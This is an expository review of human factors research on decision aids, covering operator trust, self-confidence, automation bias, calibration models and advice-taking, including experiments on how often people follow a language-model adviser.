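# Trust, responsibility and advice-taking when machines advise and people decide

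## From replacing the operator to advising the operator

A decision aid gives a person evidence, a warning or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Examples include cockpit warning systems, power station alarm panels, programs that suggest diagnoses to doctors, and the language models that many people now consult before making decisions. The person is responsible for the outcome whether or not they follow the advice. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, ask why people accept such advice and when they should. People may accept it because they trust the machine, doubt their own judgement, or believe the machine has information they lack. Researchers disagree about how much each reason explains.

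### Why the operator stayed

The field of human factors grew out of the Second World War. In *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (2020, a reissue of a much older history), the MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan recalls workspaces too cramped for large operators and controls that small operators could not reach. The remedy was to fit the machine to its user.

Engineers who automated factories and process plants wanted machines to take over the operator's control, planning and problem solving. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) wrote that designers tended to see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so as someone to eliminate from the system.

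Designers never quite managed to replace the operator. In the early 1950s the psychologist Paul Fitts listed what people and machines each did better, assigning inductive reasoning to people and computation to machines, and in principle a designer could divide the work accordingly. Knee and Schryver (1989), in *Operator Role Definition and Human System Integration*, report that designers found such lists hard to apply and often followed a cruder rule, giving the operator whatever they could not economically automate. Bainbridge had made the same complaint in 1983, pointing out that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still needs someone to do the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate. These may be "an arbitrary collection", with little support for the person doing them.

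Much of the operator's remaining work was to check that the automatic system was working and, when it was not, to step in or call someone more experienced. Bainbridge thought this close to unworkable. People can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it, so plants add automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Worse, the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet asks the operator to make sure it does the job well. The computer applies more criteria than a person can follow, and applies them faster, so nobody can check each step as it happens. At most the operator can judge, at some higher level, whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough for the task in the first place, it is unclear by what standard the operator should accept one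 decision and reject another.

Her paradox concerns machines that control, but it applies almost unchanged to machines that advise, because anyone who takes advice from a source better than themselves is in the same position. Her argument shows only that the operator cannot recompute the machine's answer in time. The operator may still have evidence of their own, such as an odd noise from a pump that no sensor picks up.

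Bainbridge gave two reasons for keeping people anyway. Some operations cost more to automate than the product is worth, and the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human in them. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, records another belief of the time, that people handled non-routine events far better than any computer, partly because nobody could write down the equations and criteria for such events. Nuclear plants divided the work roughly along these lines. Automatic systems inserted the boron rods and injected coolant in an extreme emergency, while the human supervisor took the follow-up actions and managed the less threatening failures entirely.

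In *Automation*, an undated statement, Sheridan wrote that automation "has not replaced people and never will". The "never will" was a prediction, made when, as he also noted, artificial intelligence for medical diagnosis had disappointed its users. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wrote more cautiously in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For many operators, the change was from doing the task to overseeing it.

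### The supervisor and the staff

Engineers call this new job supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy trace the term to the way a supervisor deals with subordinates. The supervisor gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed action and report back in summary. Similarly, the operator plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes where necessary and learns from the experience. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and pushes the "door open" button to override the automatic closing. Most lifts no longer have operators, so supervisory jobs can disappear too.

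Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, divided the supervisor's computer into two functions. The first passes on commands and coordinates the machines below, which he compared to the work of a production or command staff. The second is the decision aid, a "question-answerer, advice-giver" that works like a policy or research staff. The human asks it questions and then gives the orders. The aid could also be a person, such as a coach who shouts advice to an athlete. When Sheridan wrote, the newest aids were expert systems, programs that store a specialist's rules and apply them to a user's question. They were first used for work such as medical diagnosis and geological prospecting, where users were under little time pressure, but engineers were planning to bring them into nuclear control rooms, where time pressure is severe.

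An aid of this kind is a subordinate aid because the person may overrule its output, as a superior may overrule a staff adviser. It is easy to grant this right but harder to ensure that the person has good grounds to use it, for the reason Bainbridge gave.

Machines differ in how much of a decision they leave to the person. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced a scale for this in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of remotely operated underwater vehicles. Sheridan later gave a six-step version, which runs from a human who does the whole task to a machine that acts and ignores the human. Only a short part of the scale matters for advice. Suppose that a computer monitors the pressure in a chemical reactor.

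- Inform: it displays the pressure and the trend. The decision stays with the operator.
- Warn: it sounds an alarm when it registers a dangerous pressure. The decision stays with the operator.
- Recommend: it proposes opening the relief valve and waits for approval. The decision stays with the operator.
- Act unless stopped: it opens the valve after thirty seconds if the operator does nothing. The operator keeps only a veto, and silence counts as consent.

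A system that acts unless stopped is no longer a decision aid in the strict sense, even if the screen looks much the same. Knee and Schryver describe the extreme case, where the human serves as consultant to a machine that keeps all the control functions. Bainbridge pointed out that instructions are inappropriate when the operator merely carries them out, because the computer could work a more reliable actuator directly. A recommendation to a person makes sense only if the person's judgement can add something to it. Bainbridge and the engineer David Woods both worried that ready-made advice might weaken that judgement.

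### One operator, one gauge, one alarm

The reactor operator has an aid that only informs and warns. The operator looks at a gauge with a trembling needle, estimates the pressure at 40 bar and judges it normal. The aid then sounds its alarm and displays 60 bar.

If she opens the relief valve because of the alarm, that is *acceptance*, which means making or changing a decision in line with the advice. *Trust* and *reliance* are different things, though everyday speech often treats them as one. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the aid will serve her goals when the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is acting on the aid's output, whatever her attitude to it. An operator who thinks the alarm is a nuisance but opens the valve because the plant's rules require it can therefore rely on the alarm without trusting it. Sheridan and Hennessy had already noticed that operators' behaviour depends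 on how trustworthy the system seems, not on how trustworthy it is. Operators who distrust a system spend extra time checking it, and past some point they prefer to do the work themselves. Models that explain acceptance by trust build on that observation.

An operator's *self-confidence* is her estimate of how well she would do without the aid, and *self-doubt* is a lack of self-confidence. Trust and self-confidence are *calibrated* when they match the actual accuracy of the aid and the operator, respectively. An operator has calibrated self-confidence if she believes that she reads the gauge correctly nine times in ten, and does. Sheridan used "calibration" more widely, to mean agreement between one picture of the world and another, whether the second is a person's, a machine's or nature's.

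Perhaps the alarm only partly persuades her, and she revises her estimate of the pressure to 45 bar. She has moved 5 of the 20 bar between her first estimate and the aid's, so the *weight of advice* is 0.25. It would be 0 if she had ignored the aid and 1 if she had adopted its figure.

Now suppose the aid's figure comes from a second sensor, at the bottom of the vessel, whose output she cannot see. The aid then has *hidden information*, which is evidence that bears on the decision and that only one party has. She can have hidden information too, such as a fitter's warning that morning that the bottom sensor sticks. Sheridan's diagrams allow for both cases, since the person and the aid each receive measurements from the plant, and each may receive some that the other does not.

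*Misuse* means the operator relies on the aid when she should not, and *disuse* means she fails to rely on it when she should. *Automation bias* is narrower and means she follows the alarm instead of checking other available evidence, such as a nearby gauge. After an accident, investigators will ask who was responsible, which can mean two things. Her *role responsibility* is the duty that comes with her post, and she must answer for it whether or not she looked at the gauge. Her *causal responsibility* is the share of the outcome that her own judgement caused. If she opens the valve every time the alarm sounds, without thinking, her causal responsibility may be close to zero, but she still has her full role responsibility.

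### When advice gives a reason to change a decision

A person who makes the final decision has reason to change their mind on advice only if they doubt their own answer or suspect that the adviser knows something they do not. This follows from basic probability.

Suppose that before the alarm the operator puts the chance of dangerous pressure at 2 per cent, or odds of 1 to 49. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, she should multiply those odds by a ratio: the probability of this alarm if the pressure is dangerous, divided by its probability if the pressure is safe, given everything she has already taken into account. Suppose first that the alarm runs off the gauge she has just read. If she is sure of the reading and of what it means, the alarm is a reaction to a number she already has, so it is equally likely whether the pressure is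 dangerous or safe. The ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 49.

The ratio can be higher if she is unsure that she read the trembling needle correctly, or that 40 bar is safe at this stage of the process, because then even an alarm from the same gauge is a useful check on her. It can also be higher if the alarm draws on the sensor at the bottom of the vessel. If that alarm is ten times more likely when the pressure is dangerous than when it is safe, her odds become 10 to 49, a probability of about 17 per cent. This is ample reason to open the valve if a burst reactor costs far more than an hour's lost production. If the failure were cheaper and the shutdown more expensive, she could revise her estimate by the same amount and still be right to do nothing, because the doubt would be too small to justify the shutdown.

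Sheridan noted that a person who gives a possibility zero probability will not change their mind on any amount of evidence, since zero multiplied by anything is still zero. In his view, the best decision maker knows when to be confident and when to hedge. He proposed measuring that skill by asking people to predict whether they would succeed, then comparing how often they had predicted success when they succeeded with how often they had predicted it when they failed.

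So far the claim is about when a change of mind is justified. It can also be read as a description of behaviour, that people keep their first answer unless they doubt it or suspect hidden information, and this description could be false even if the rule is sound. Fischhoff, in *Human Decision Making*, warned that people may adopt an aid's recommendations only when these agree with their own faulty intuitions. Such people keep answers that they have good reason to doubt. Something similar may lie behind a study by Ephrath, cited by Bainbridge, in which computer aiding made performance worse because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer only added to the workload. People can also fail in the opposite way. An operator may be quite sure of her reading and still open the valve as the alarm advises, because that is less trouble than overriding the alarm or because she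 does not want to explain later why she ignored it.

One experiment shows how hard it is to tell from behaviour alone how people use advice. In *Automated decision aids*, participants judged whether aircraft were heading for a conflict, either unaided or with an aid that was 75 or 95 per cent reliable. Those with an aid were more accurate than those without when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong. The researchers then fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence for each possible answer until the evidence for one reaches a threshold. Participants mostly treated the less reliable aid as an adviser, whereas the more reliable aid's advice entered directly into the evidence they were gathering. Participants who used the advice more in this second way also tended to report more trust.

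The summary results of *Automated decision aids* do not establish whether the participants doubted their own answers, so they don't show that the participants had stopped deciding for themselves. Relying on an aid that is right 95 times in 100 may be reasonable for someone who does worse alone. To test the description, a researcher has to record what the operator thought, and how sure she was, before the alarm sounded. To test the rule, the researcher also needs to know the true pressure in the vessel, and whether the operators who changed their minds for one of the two permitted reasons ended up right more often than the rest.

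## The view that people accept advice when they trust the machine

On this view, whether people accept advice depends on what they expect of the aid, and only indirectly on how good it is. People ignore accurate aids they distrust and follow poor ones they trust, which does harm. Sheridan and Hennessy supplied the core of the idea in 1984, when they linked operators' behaviour to how trustworthy a system seems. They divided trust into two expectations: that the operator will want the result, and that she can predict what the system will do, which people value even when they cannot avoid a bad result.

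The view is most persuasive where the person cannot check the advice. Bainbridge's operator cannot recompute the computer's answer in time, yet she must act on it or set it aside. In *Trust in automation*, a long review of the field, the engineers John Lee and Katrina See (2004) argue that trust guides such decisions when a machine is too complex to understand fully and the situation is too unusual for procedures to cover. They expect trust to matter less where fixed procedures settle what to do.

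A clean test of this idea would keep the aid the same and change only what people believe about it. Bliss, Dunn and Fuller came close to this in 1995 with an alarm. People usually respond more slowly to warnings after a run of false alarms, but a rumour that the alarm gave fewer false alarms than it really did could counteract the delay.

Beliefs can also be wrong from the start. Sheridan and Hennessy expected novices to distrust a new system and thought this was usually appropriate. But they also cited a 1982 study by Wood suggesting that fairly inexperienced operators might hand a task to a computer algorithm even when readily available evidence showed that they did it better and faster themselves.

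### A model taken from trust between people

Sheridan and Hennessy called for a theory of trust in supervisory control. Muir proposed one in 1987 and 1994, based on theories about how people trust each other. Jieun Lee's doctoral thesis, *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (University of Tsukuba, 2020), explains how Muir combined two of those theories.

Barber, writing about trust in society, described it as a set of expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that others will perform their roles competently, and that they will meet their duty to put other people's interests before their own when the situation demands it. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna studied how trust grows in close relationships. In their account, it begins with *predictability*, when a partner acts consistently, moves on to *dependability*, when one trusts the partner's character rather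 than just the partner's actions, and ends in *faith* that the partner will remain caring in new situations.

Muir crossed the two accounts to make a grid. In the row for competence, a new operator expects only that the machine's behaviour is predictable. With more experience, she expects the machine to be dependable by nature, and eventually to stay dependable under conditions she has not yet seen. Muir predicted that operators would pass through these stages in that order as they got to know a machine.

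A machine has no motives for people to have faith in. Lee and See reply that designers build their intentions into machines, and that people readily attribute motives to machines that speak. They also describe a 2000 experiment in which Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan compared trust in machines with trust in people. Operators of a simulated plant could hand over a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator, but the same program ran the pump in both cases. When the program performed worse, trust dropped quickly whichever partner the operators thought they had. Trust was more closely related to the decision to hand over the pump when they thought the partner was a machine. Lewandowsky and colleagues suggested that operators may see themselves as ultimately responsible for what a machine does, but as sharing responsibility with a colleague. If so, the theory of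 trust between people that Muir borrowed may fit trust in machines better than trust in people.

### What trust rests on and how closely it can fit

Lee and See replaced the stages with three kinds of evidence, which Lee and the psychologist Neville Moray had distinguished in 1992. *Performance* is what the aid does, now and in the past. *Process* is how it works. *Purpose* is why its designers made it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. The reactor operator may know that her alarm has caught nineteen of the last twenty dangerous pressures (performance), that it ignores spikes shorter than a second (process), and that its makers meant it for slow build-ups, not sudden leaks (purpose).

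She can also reason from one kind of evidence to another. If she knows the alarm ignores short spikes, she can predict that it will miss some leaks. Lee and See argue that trust tends to be robust when it rests on several kinds of evidence and can collapse when it rests on only one. An operator who knows only the alarm's record has no other basis for trusting it if it starts making mistakes.

The aim is calibrated trust. Overtrust can lead to misuse. In Lee and See's example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Distrust can lead to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers that might have helped them.

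A person's trust can match a machine's average accuracy and still be wrong nearly all the time. Suppose a reactor alarm is right 95 per cent of the time in steady running and 55 per cent during start-up, and the plant spends equal time in each. An operator who always trusts it at 75 per cent matches its average accuracy, but she trusts it too little in steady running and too much during start-up, when a false sense of security may do the most harm. Her trust lacks what Lee and See call *temporal specificity*, because it doesn't follow changes in the aid's capability from one moment to the next. Trust has *functional specificity* when it follows differences in capability between parts of a system, so that an operator trusts the pressure alarm while doubting the temperature alarm on the same panel. They use *resolution* for how far trust moves when capability moves. If the alarm's accuracy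 drops by 40 points and her trust by 5, her resolution is poor.

### The pasteurisation plant

Muir and Moray tested the model on a simulated plant that pasteurises milk. Raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater, and a valve then sorts it by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat. Hotter milk is burnt and goes to waste, and cooler milk returns to the start. The operator tries to pasteurise as much milk as possible. She controls the heating by hand, but can either set the pump herself or leave it to an automatic controller. The experimenters could compare this choice, a measure of her reliance on the controller, with her ratings of trust.

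The experimenters also built in faults. The pump could deliver exactly the rate requested, 10 per cent more every time, or an amount that varied randomly around the request. Its display could be accurate or wrong in the same two ways, which made nine versions of the plant.

Muir and Moray (1996) reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced that trust, even a fault that did not harm the plant's output. Distrust of one function of the pump spread to its other function but not to an independent component of the same plant. Trust and use were closely related. Operators used the automation they trusted and otherwise ran the pump by hand, and they watched trusted automation less.

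Two findings complicate the model. Operators' trust did not grow in the order Muir had predicted. Faith best predicted overall trust at first, then dependability, and later predictability. Lee and See's plausible explanation is that the operators had read what the automation was for before they had seen how it performed, so their trust had to start from its purpose. A small fault with unpredictable results also lowered trust more than a large constant one, presumably because operators can learn to correct for a constant error.

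Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, also on a simulated pasteurisation plant, followed trust over time. After a passing fault, trust fell and then recovered. When the fault was permanent, trust fell until the operators understood it and learned to work around it, and then began to rise although the plant was no better. Neither change was immediate. Lee and See describe it with a first-order differential equation, which in its simplest form is

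dT/dt = (T* − T)/τ

T is present trust, T* is the level at which trust would settle if the machine kept behaving as it does now, and τ is a time constant that measures how slowly the person adjusts. Suppose trust is 80 out of 100, a fault lowers the settling level to 40, and τ is five runs of the plant. Trust drops fastest at first, reaching about 55 after five runs and 45 after ten. An operator with a long time constant will keep trusting the machine for some time after it breaks and distrusting it for some time after it is repaired.

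In the 1992 experiment, trust did not fully return to its old level. Lee and See attribute this to a feedback loop. People don't use a machine they distrust, so they see little of what it can do and have no reason to revise their opinion. Two operators with slightly different first impressions can therefore end up with one using only automatic control and the other only manual. The loop may also explain why researchers have given different estimates, of 90, 70 and 60 per cent, for the reliability below which trust collapses.

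Trust could recover more easily in a decision aid than in a device like the pump controller, which does the task itself. An operator who takes over the pump can no longer see what the controller would have done. An alarm or a diagnostic program keeps giving results even when its user ignores them, so she can notice that it has improved if she later learns what was true.

Jieun Lee rebuilt the plant in new software and repeated the first experiment with twelve male students, more operators than the original had. They trained for between 8 and 17 sessions of about three hours. Three of them crashed the plant by letting the main vat run dry, which left nine to analyse. Two of the original findings did not reappear. Muir and Moray had found that errors in the pump and errors in its display both lowered trust. In the replication, only the display errors had a clear effect, and it was modest. Average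 trust was 83 out of 100 with an accurate display and 75 with a randomly wrong one. Dependability, rather than faith, was the best predictor of trust at every stage, from the first use of the automatic pump to the experiment itself. In her later studies, in a driving simulator and with engineering students on the same plant, dependability was again mostly the best predictor.

Nine people are too few for regressions to establish the order in which trust develops, and at two of the stages the ratings of predictability and dependability overlapped so much that the analysis could barely separate them. Trust was still linked to use, but weakly. Its correlation with time spent in automatic mode was 0.31, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation in use. Three operators ran the pump only by hand and three only automatically, whatever the fault, so most of the correlation probably reflects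 differences between people who had already decided how to run it. Lee and See's feedback loop would produce this split, but the split leaves little room for trust to guide behaviour from one run to the next.

### After the machine errs

Muir and Moray found that any sign of incompetence reduces trust. In a well-known 2015 paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported a related effect, that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them err. They called this *algorithm aversion*, a term that is now widely used. One possible reason, which Dzindolet and colleagues had proposed in 2002, is that people who expect automation to be perfect may stop using it when they find that it isn't. In 2019, however, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a human one.

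These results are compatible if people begin with high expectations of machines and lower them when they see mistakes. Experiments published in 2026 support that reading, with one large qualification. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and state their confidence in each answer. Participants then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" and answered them again. The adviser was a language model instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned. On the first four questions it was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. On the fifth it always argued against the participant's own answer.

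The first experiment had 123 students, who learned the correct answer after each conversation. The second had 128, who did not. In both, the fifth question was one the participant had been very unsure about. In the third, with 420 students, the researchers assigned feedback at random. They used as the fifth question the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant had to persuade them to give up a correct answer. Some of these 420 saw only a hint instead of having a conversation. The table shows the share of people who switched to the assistant's answer on the fifth question after a conversation.

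| Experiment | Feedback | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, sure and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3, sure and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

People who received feedback became warier of an assistant that had been wrong, but those who received none treated an assistant that had given four wrong answers much like one that had given four right ones. This is consistent with the trust view as Lee and See state it, because trust cannot follow performance that people cannot see. It also shows how much the findings of the plant experiments depended on their setting. Someone running a milk plant soon sees the results, but someone who asks about a diet, a career or a point of history may never learn whether the advice was right.

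A fourth experiment compared the language model with human advisers. Of the 386 adults, 263 made decisions and received feedback, and the others acted as advisers. On the fifth question, the model persuaded 90 per cent of people after a perfect record, but only 55 per cent after being wrong half the time. Human advisers persuaded 51 and 45 per cent. A bad record therefore reduced the model's influence far more than a person's, which resembles algorithm aversion. But a model that had been wrong half the time still persuaded about as many people as a human who had always been right. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often knew little about the subject, and more expert advisers might have persuaded more people.

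The model also began with an advantage. When it disagreed with participants on the first question, 83 per cent changed their answers to match, compared with 50 per cent when the adviser was human. These results show little sign of the distrustful novice Sheridan and Hennessy described. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is lost rather than gained. But they counted how many people changed their answers, which measures reliance, and critics of this view mainly question whether reliance reveals trust.

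### Ratings that behaviour did not follow

Trust is an attitude, and people do not necessarily act on their attitudes. Older studies had already found mismatches between the two. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one, although the same people said they preferred automated aids. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested whether people with a complacent attitude to automation would miss its failures, as was assumed. But when the automation's reliability was constant, those who scored high on complacency detected 53 per cent of the failures, while those who scored low detected 19 per cent.

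Jones and colleagues asked participants to rate the assistant after the fifth question, and again their behaviour did not match their opinions. In the first experiment, participants who had met the always-wrong assistant gave it 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, against 4.1 for the always-right one. Yet 61 per cent of them had just followed its advice, when about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. In the second experiment, without feedback, participants rated how often the assistant had said incorrect things. On a seven-point scale, they placed the always-wrong assistant at 4.0 and the always-right one at 3.0, but they followed the two equally often.

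The second experiment is weaker evidence against the view than the other case. Its ratings of reliability, which are closer to trust than estimates of errors are, did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants seem to have noticed the assistant's mistakes without concluding that it was untrustworthy, so their behaviour may have matched their trust even though it did not match their beliefs about its errors.

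The first experiment is harder for this view to explain, because people rated the assistant's reliability low and most of them had followed it. They probably followed it partly because they had little confidence of their own, averaging 21 per cent at the start of the fifth question, and partly because the assistant gave reasons. In the third experiment, among people who received feedback, 21 per cent followed the always-wrong assistant after a conversation, compared with 6 per cent when it merely stated its answer. A person can find an argument convincing without trusting whoever makes it, and a theory about trust in the source does not account for this. The ratings also came after the last decision and the feedback on it, so they may not reflect what people thought when they chose.

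Lee and See had allowed for such gaps, writing that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". They adapt a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances permit. Trust is the attitude, and other factors can affect both what an operator intends and whether she acts on it. She may trust the automation but judge that switching it on takes more effort than it saves, or intend to use it and run out of time. Her intentions also depend on workload, perceived risk and confidence in her own skill, which Lee and Moray compared with trust in a 1994 experiment. Some operators deliberately make the plant run worse for a while to learn how the automation behaves.

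The reply is reasonable, but it can be made to fit almost any result. If trust is only one influence among many, a researcher who finds that trust and behaviour disagree can always name another influence. To be definite, the view must predict that changing people's trust and nothing else will change their behaviour. Some evidence supports this prediction. The rumour about false alarms changed how people responded to an alarm that had not changed. Jieun Lee describes a driving study by Körber and colleagues in which an introduction designed to raise trust in an automated car changed how drivers relied on it and made them less attentive. So trust has an effect of its own, but its size relative to the other influences is much less certain, and the weak correlation in the Tsukuba plant is a reason not to assume that trust dominates.

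### Measuring trust and reliance separately

Part of the dispute comes from definitions. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, warns that researchers often confuse a machine's trustworthiness with a user's trust in it. He lists reliability, usefulness, robustness, understandability and openness about what it will do next as properties of the machine, and familiarity and dependence as belonging to the user. But he also allows researchers to measure trust by what people say they intend or by whether they use the machine. If use counts as a measure of trust, no experiment can show that people use machines they distrust.

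In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust don't show whether people rely on advice when they should. They recommend measuring trust and reliance separately. A person may trust a system highly because it agrees with her, or depend on one she distrusts because she has no alternative. Agreement with the aid doesn't show appropriate reliance either, because a person who agrees may have recognised good advice or reached the same answer alone.

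The remedy is to record the person's answer both before and after the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies did. *Relative AI reliance* is then how often the person changes to the right answer when she was wrong at first and the aid was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often she keeps her answer when she was right at first and the aid was wrong. A person who always follows the aid scores 100 per cent on relative AI reliance and zero on relative self-reliance, and a person who never follows it scores the reverse. Both measures need questions with known answers, and many questions that people ask language models don't have one. The evidence so far also comes mainly from lay people, who were the participants in 20 of the 22 studies.

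In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, everyone's initial answer to the fifth question was right and the assistant's was wrong, so relative self-reliance is the share of people who kept their answer. Among people who received feedback, it was 79 per cent after an assistant that had always been wrong and 33 per cent after one that had always been right. Among people who received none, the figures were 52 and 62 per cent. Feedback thus made people more likely to reject the wrong advice if the assistant had always been wrong, and less likely to reject it if the assistant had always been right. By this measure, the two-thirds who switched after feedback on the always-right assistant relied on it inappropriately. But their trust was not foolish, since they had just seen it answer all four earlier questions correctly, including two on which they had been confident of the opposite answer.

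## The view that people accept advice when they doubt themselves

In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, people followed an assistant they rated as unreliable. Self-doubt may explain this, because someone with almost no idea of the answer loses little by taking a doubtful suggestion.

On this view, people accept advice when they doubt their own judgement. They need not think highly of the aid, as long as they think they would do worse on their own. A moderate version is that self-doubt makes acceptance more likely. A strict version is that people without any doubt keep their own answer unless they suspect that the aid has information they can't see. Most experiments test only the moderate version.

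### Trust minus self-confidence

Lee and Moray built this comparison into a model in 1994, using the simulated pasteurisation plant from their 1992 experiment. In the 1992 experiment, as *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes it, participants controlled two pumps and a heater and could set each one to automatic or run it by hand. They had ten training runs and then fifty more over three days, with pump faults on the 26th and 40th runs. In the 1994 experiment, operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant themselves. They generally chose automatic control when their trust was higher than their self-confidence, and manual control when it was lower.

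Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, summarise what the model contains. In simplified form it is

use now = a × (use on the previous run) + c × (trust − self-confidence) + bias

Use is the share of a run for which the operator leaves a controller on automatic, a and c are positive constants, and bias is each operator's leaning towards one kind of control. The term for the previous run represents inertia, because an operator tends to stay in a chosen mode for a while even when her ratings have begun to favour the other.

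The model fitted the operators' behaviour well. In Lee's doctoral thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), it accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 per cent of the variation in use, depending on the controller, and it held under different faults in a further experiment. This fit cannot all be attributed to self-doubt, because the model also includes inertia and bias. When operators rarely change mode, their last choice is already a good predictor of their next one.

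Because operators seldom divided a run between the two modes, their use of automation did not rise in proportion to the difference between trust and self-confidence. It followed an S-shaped curve:

y = 100 / (1 + e^(−s(x − b)))

Here y is the probability, in per cent, of using automatic control, x is trust minus self-confidence, s sets the steepness of the curve and b shifts it towards one mode. Gao and Lee simulated the operators of a similar plant, which pasteurised orange juice, and found that s = 5.13 and b = −0.09 described the results. On this curve, an operator whose trust and self-confidence are equal has a 61 per cent chance of using the automation. The chance rises to 95 per cent if her trust exceeds her self-confidence by 0.5, on a scale from about 0 to 1, and falls to 11 per cent if it is lower by 0.5.

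Gao and Lee explain part of the inertia with a threshold. Their simulated operator changes mode only when the difference between her trust and her self-confidence favours the other mode by more than 0.27. If her self-confidence stays at 0.6 and the plant is on automatic, a fault that lowers her trust from 0.8 to 0.5 will not make her take over, because her trust would have to fall below 0.33. Once she has taken over, it must rise above 0.87 before she hands control back. Without a threshold, the simulated operators switched modes far more often than the 24 real ones had, and with a threshold of 0.7 they never revised their first choice. But Gao and Lee chose 0.27 partly because it fitted the data, so the fit is only weak evidence that real operators work this way.

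Self-confidence also depends on evidence, which operators get mostly by doing the work. In the data that Gao and Lee used, self-confidence dropped slightly when manual control became faulty, and rose considerably when operators took over from faulty automation and ran the plant by hand. An operator who doubts herself from the start and leaves the automation on never gets this evidence, so her doubt may last even if she would have done well. Lee and See describe a similar feedback loop for trust.

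The comparison between self-confidence and trust applies to alarms too. Wiczorek and Meyer call it the "confidence vs. trust hypothesis" in *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*. Operators often rely on alarm systems so little that they and the alarm together tell danger from safety less well than the alarm would alone. They may overrate their own skill, underrate the alarm, or both. A researcher who records only what operators do can't tell which, and so can't tell whether to show them their own mistakes or the alarm's record.

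### How far people move towards an adviser

A pump is on automatic or it isn't, but people can accept an estimate in part. Psychologists study this with what they call a judge-adviser system. One person, the judge, makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then makes a final one. Written as a formula, the weight of advice is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

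In *Receiving Other People's Advice*, Yaniv (2004) asked students questions such as what year the Suez Canal opened. If a student first guesses 1905, sees that an adviser guessed 1830, and settles on 1890, she has moved 15 of the 75 years between the two guesses. Her weight of advice is therefore (1890 − 1905) / (1830 − 1905) = 0.2. The canal opened in 1869, so a weight of 0.48 would have given her the correct year.

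The measure makes sense only when the final estimate lies between the person's first estimate and the adviser's, as it did in more than 95 per cent of Yaniv's cases. It is undefined when the two estimates are the same, although such agreement can make people much more confident.

In real decisions nobody knows the answer in advance, so the best weight depends on how large each party's errors tend to be. If the two parties' errors are independent, and neither party leans consistently too high or too low, the weight that makes the expected squared error smallest is

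w = P² / (P² + A²)

where P is the typical size of the person's error and A that of the adviser's. Two equally good judges should therefore meet in the middle, with a weight of 0.5. If the person's errors are typically twice as large as the adviser's, the weight should be 0.8. So there is a right amount of self-doubt, and it depends on the adviser's errors as well as one's own.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people gave advice less weight than their own opinion. They were sensitive to the quality of the advice but discounted both good and poor advice. Advisers also lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one, much as a machine's failures lower trust more than its successes raise it.

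In Yaniv's first study in 2004, 30 undergraduates dated 15 historical events. For each one, the computer then showed them a randomly chosen guess from an earlier student, and they could revise their own. They earned a bonus for accuracy. The advisers were, if anything, slightly more accurate than the students, with an average error of 49.6 years against 56.1. Yet the average weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. Yaniv used the true dates to calculate the best weight for each answer, and these weights averaged 0.44.

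The mistake did little harm to accuracy. The advice had already reduced the average error by about a fifth, to 44.8 years, and an extra 0.17 of weight on every answer would have reduced it by only another 3 to 6 per cent. Considering a second opinion at all seems to matter more than weighting it exactly right. The loss grows with more advisers, and Yaniv and colleagues (2012) call it considerable, because people give the other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two of them or eight.

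Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they can inspect the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. He prefers this explanation to vanity, partly because students who knew less gave the advice more weight, which a general bias in one's own favour would not readily explain. That doesn't rule out vanity, since people could all overrate themselves and still notice when they know little about a subject. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that discounting may be sensible. Participants would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice, but they also have to live outside the laboratory, where people who trust too readily can come to serious harm.

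### The same advice from a person or an algorithm

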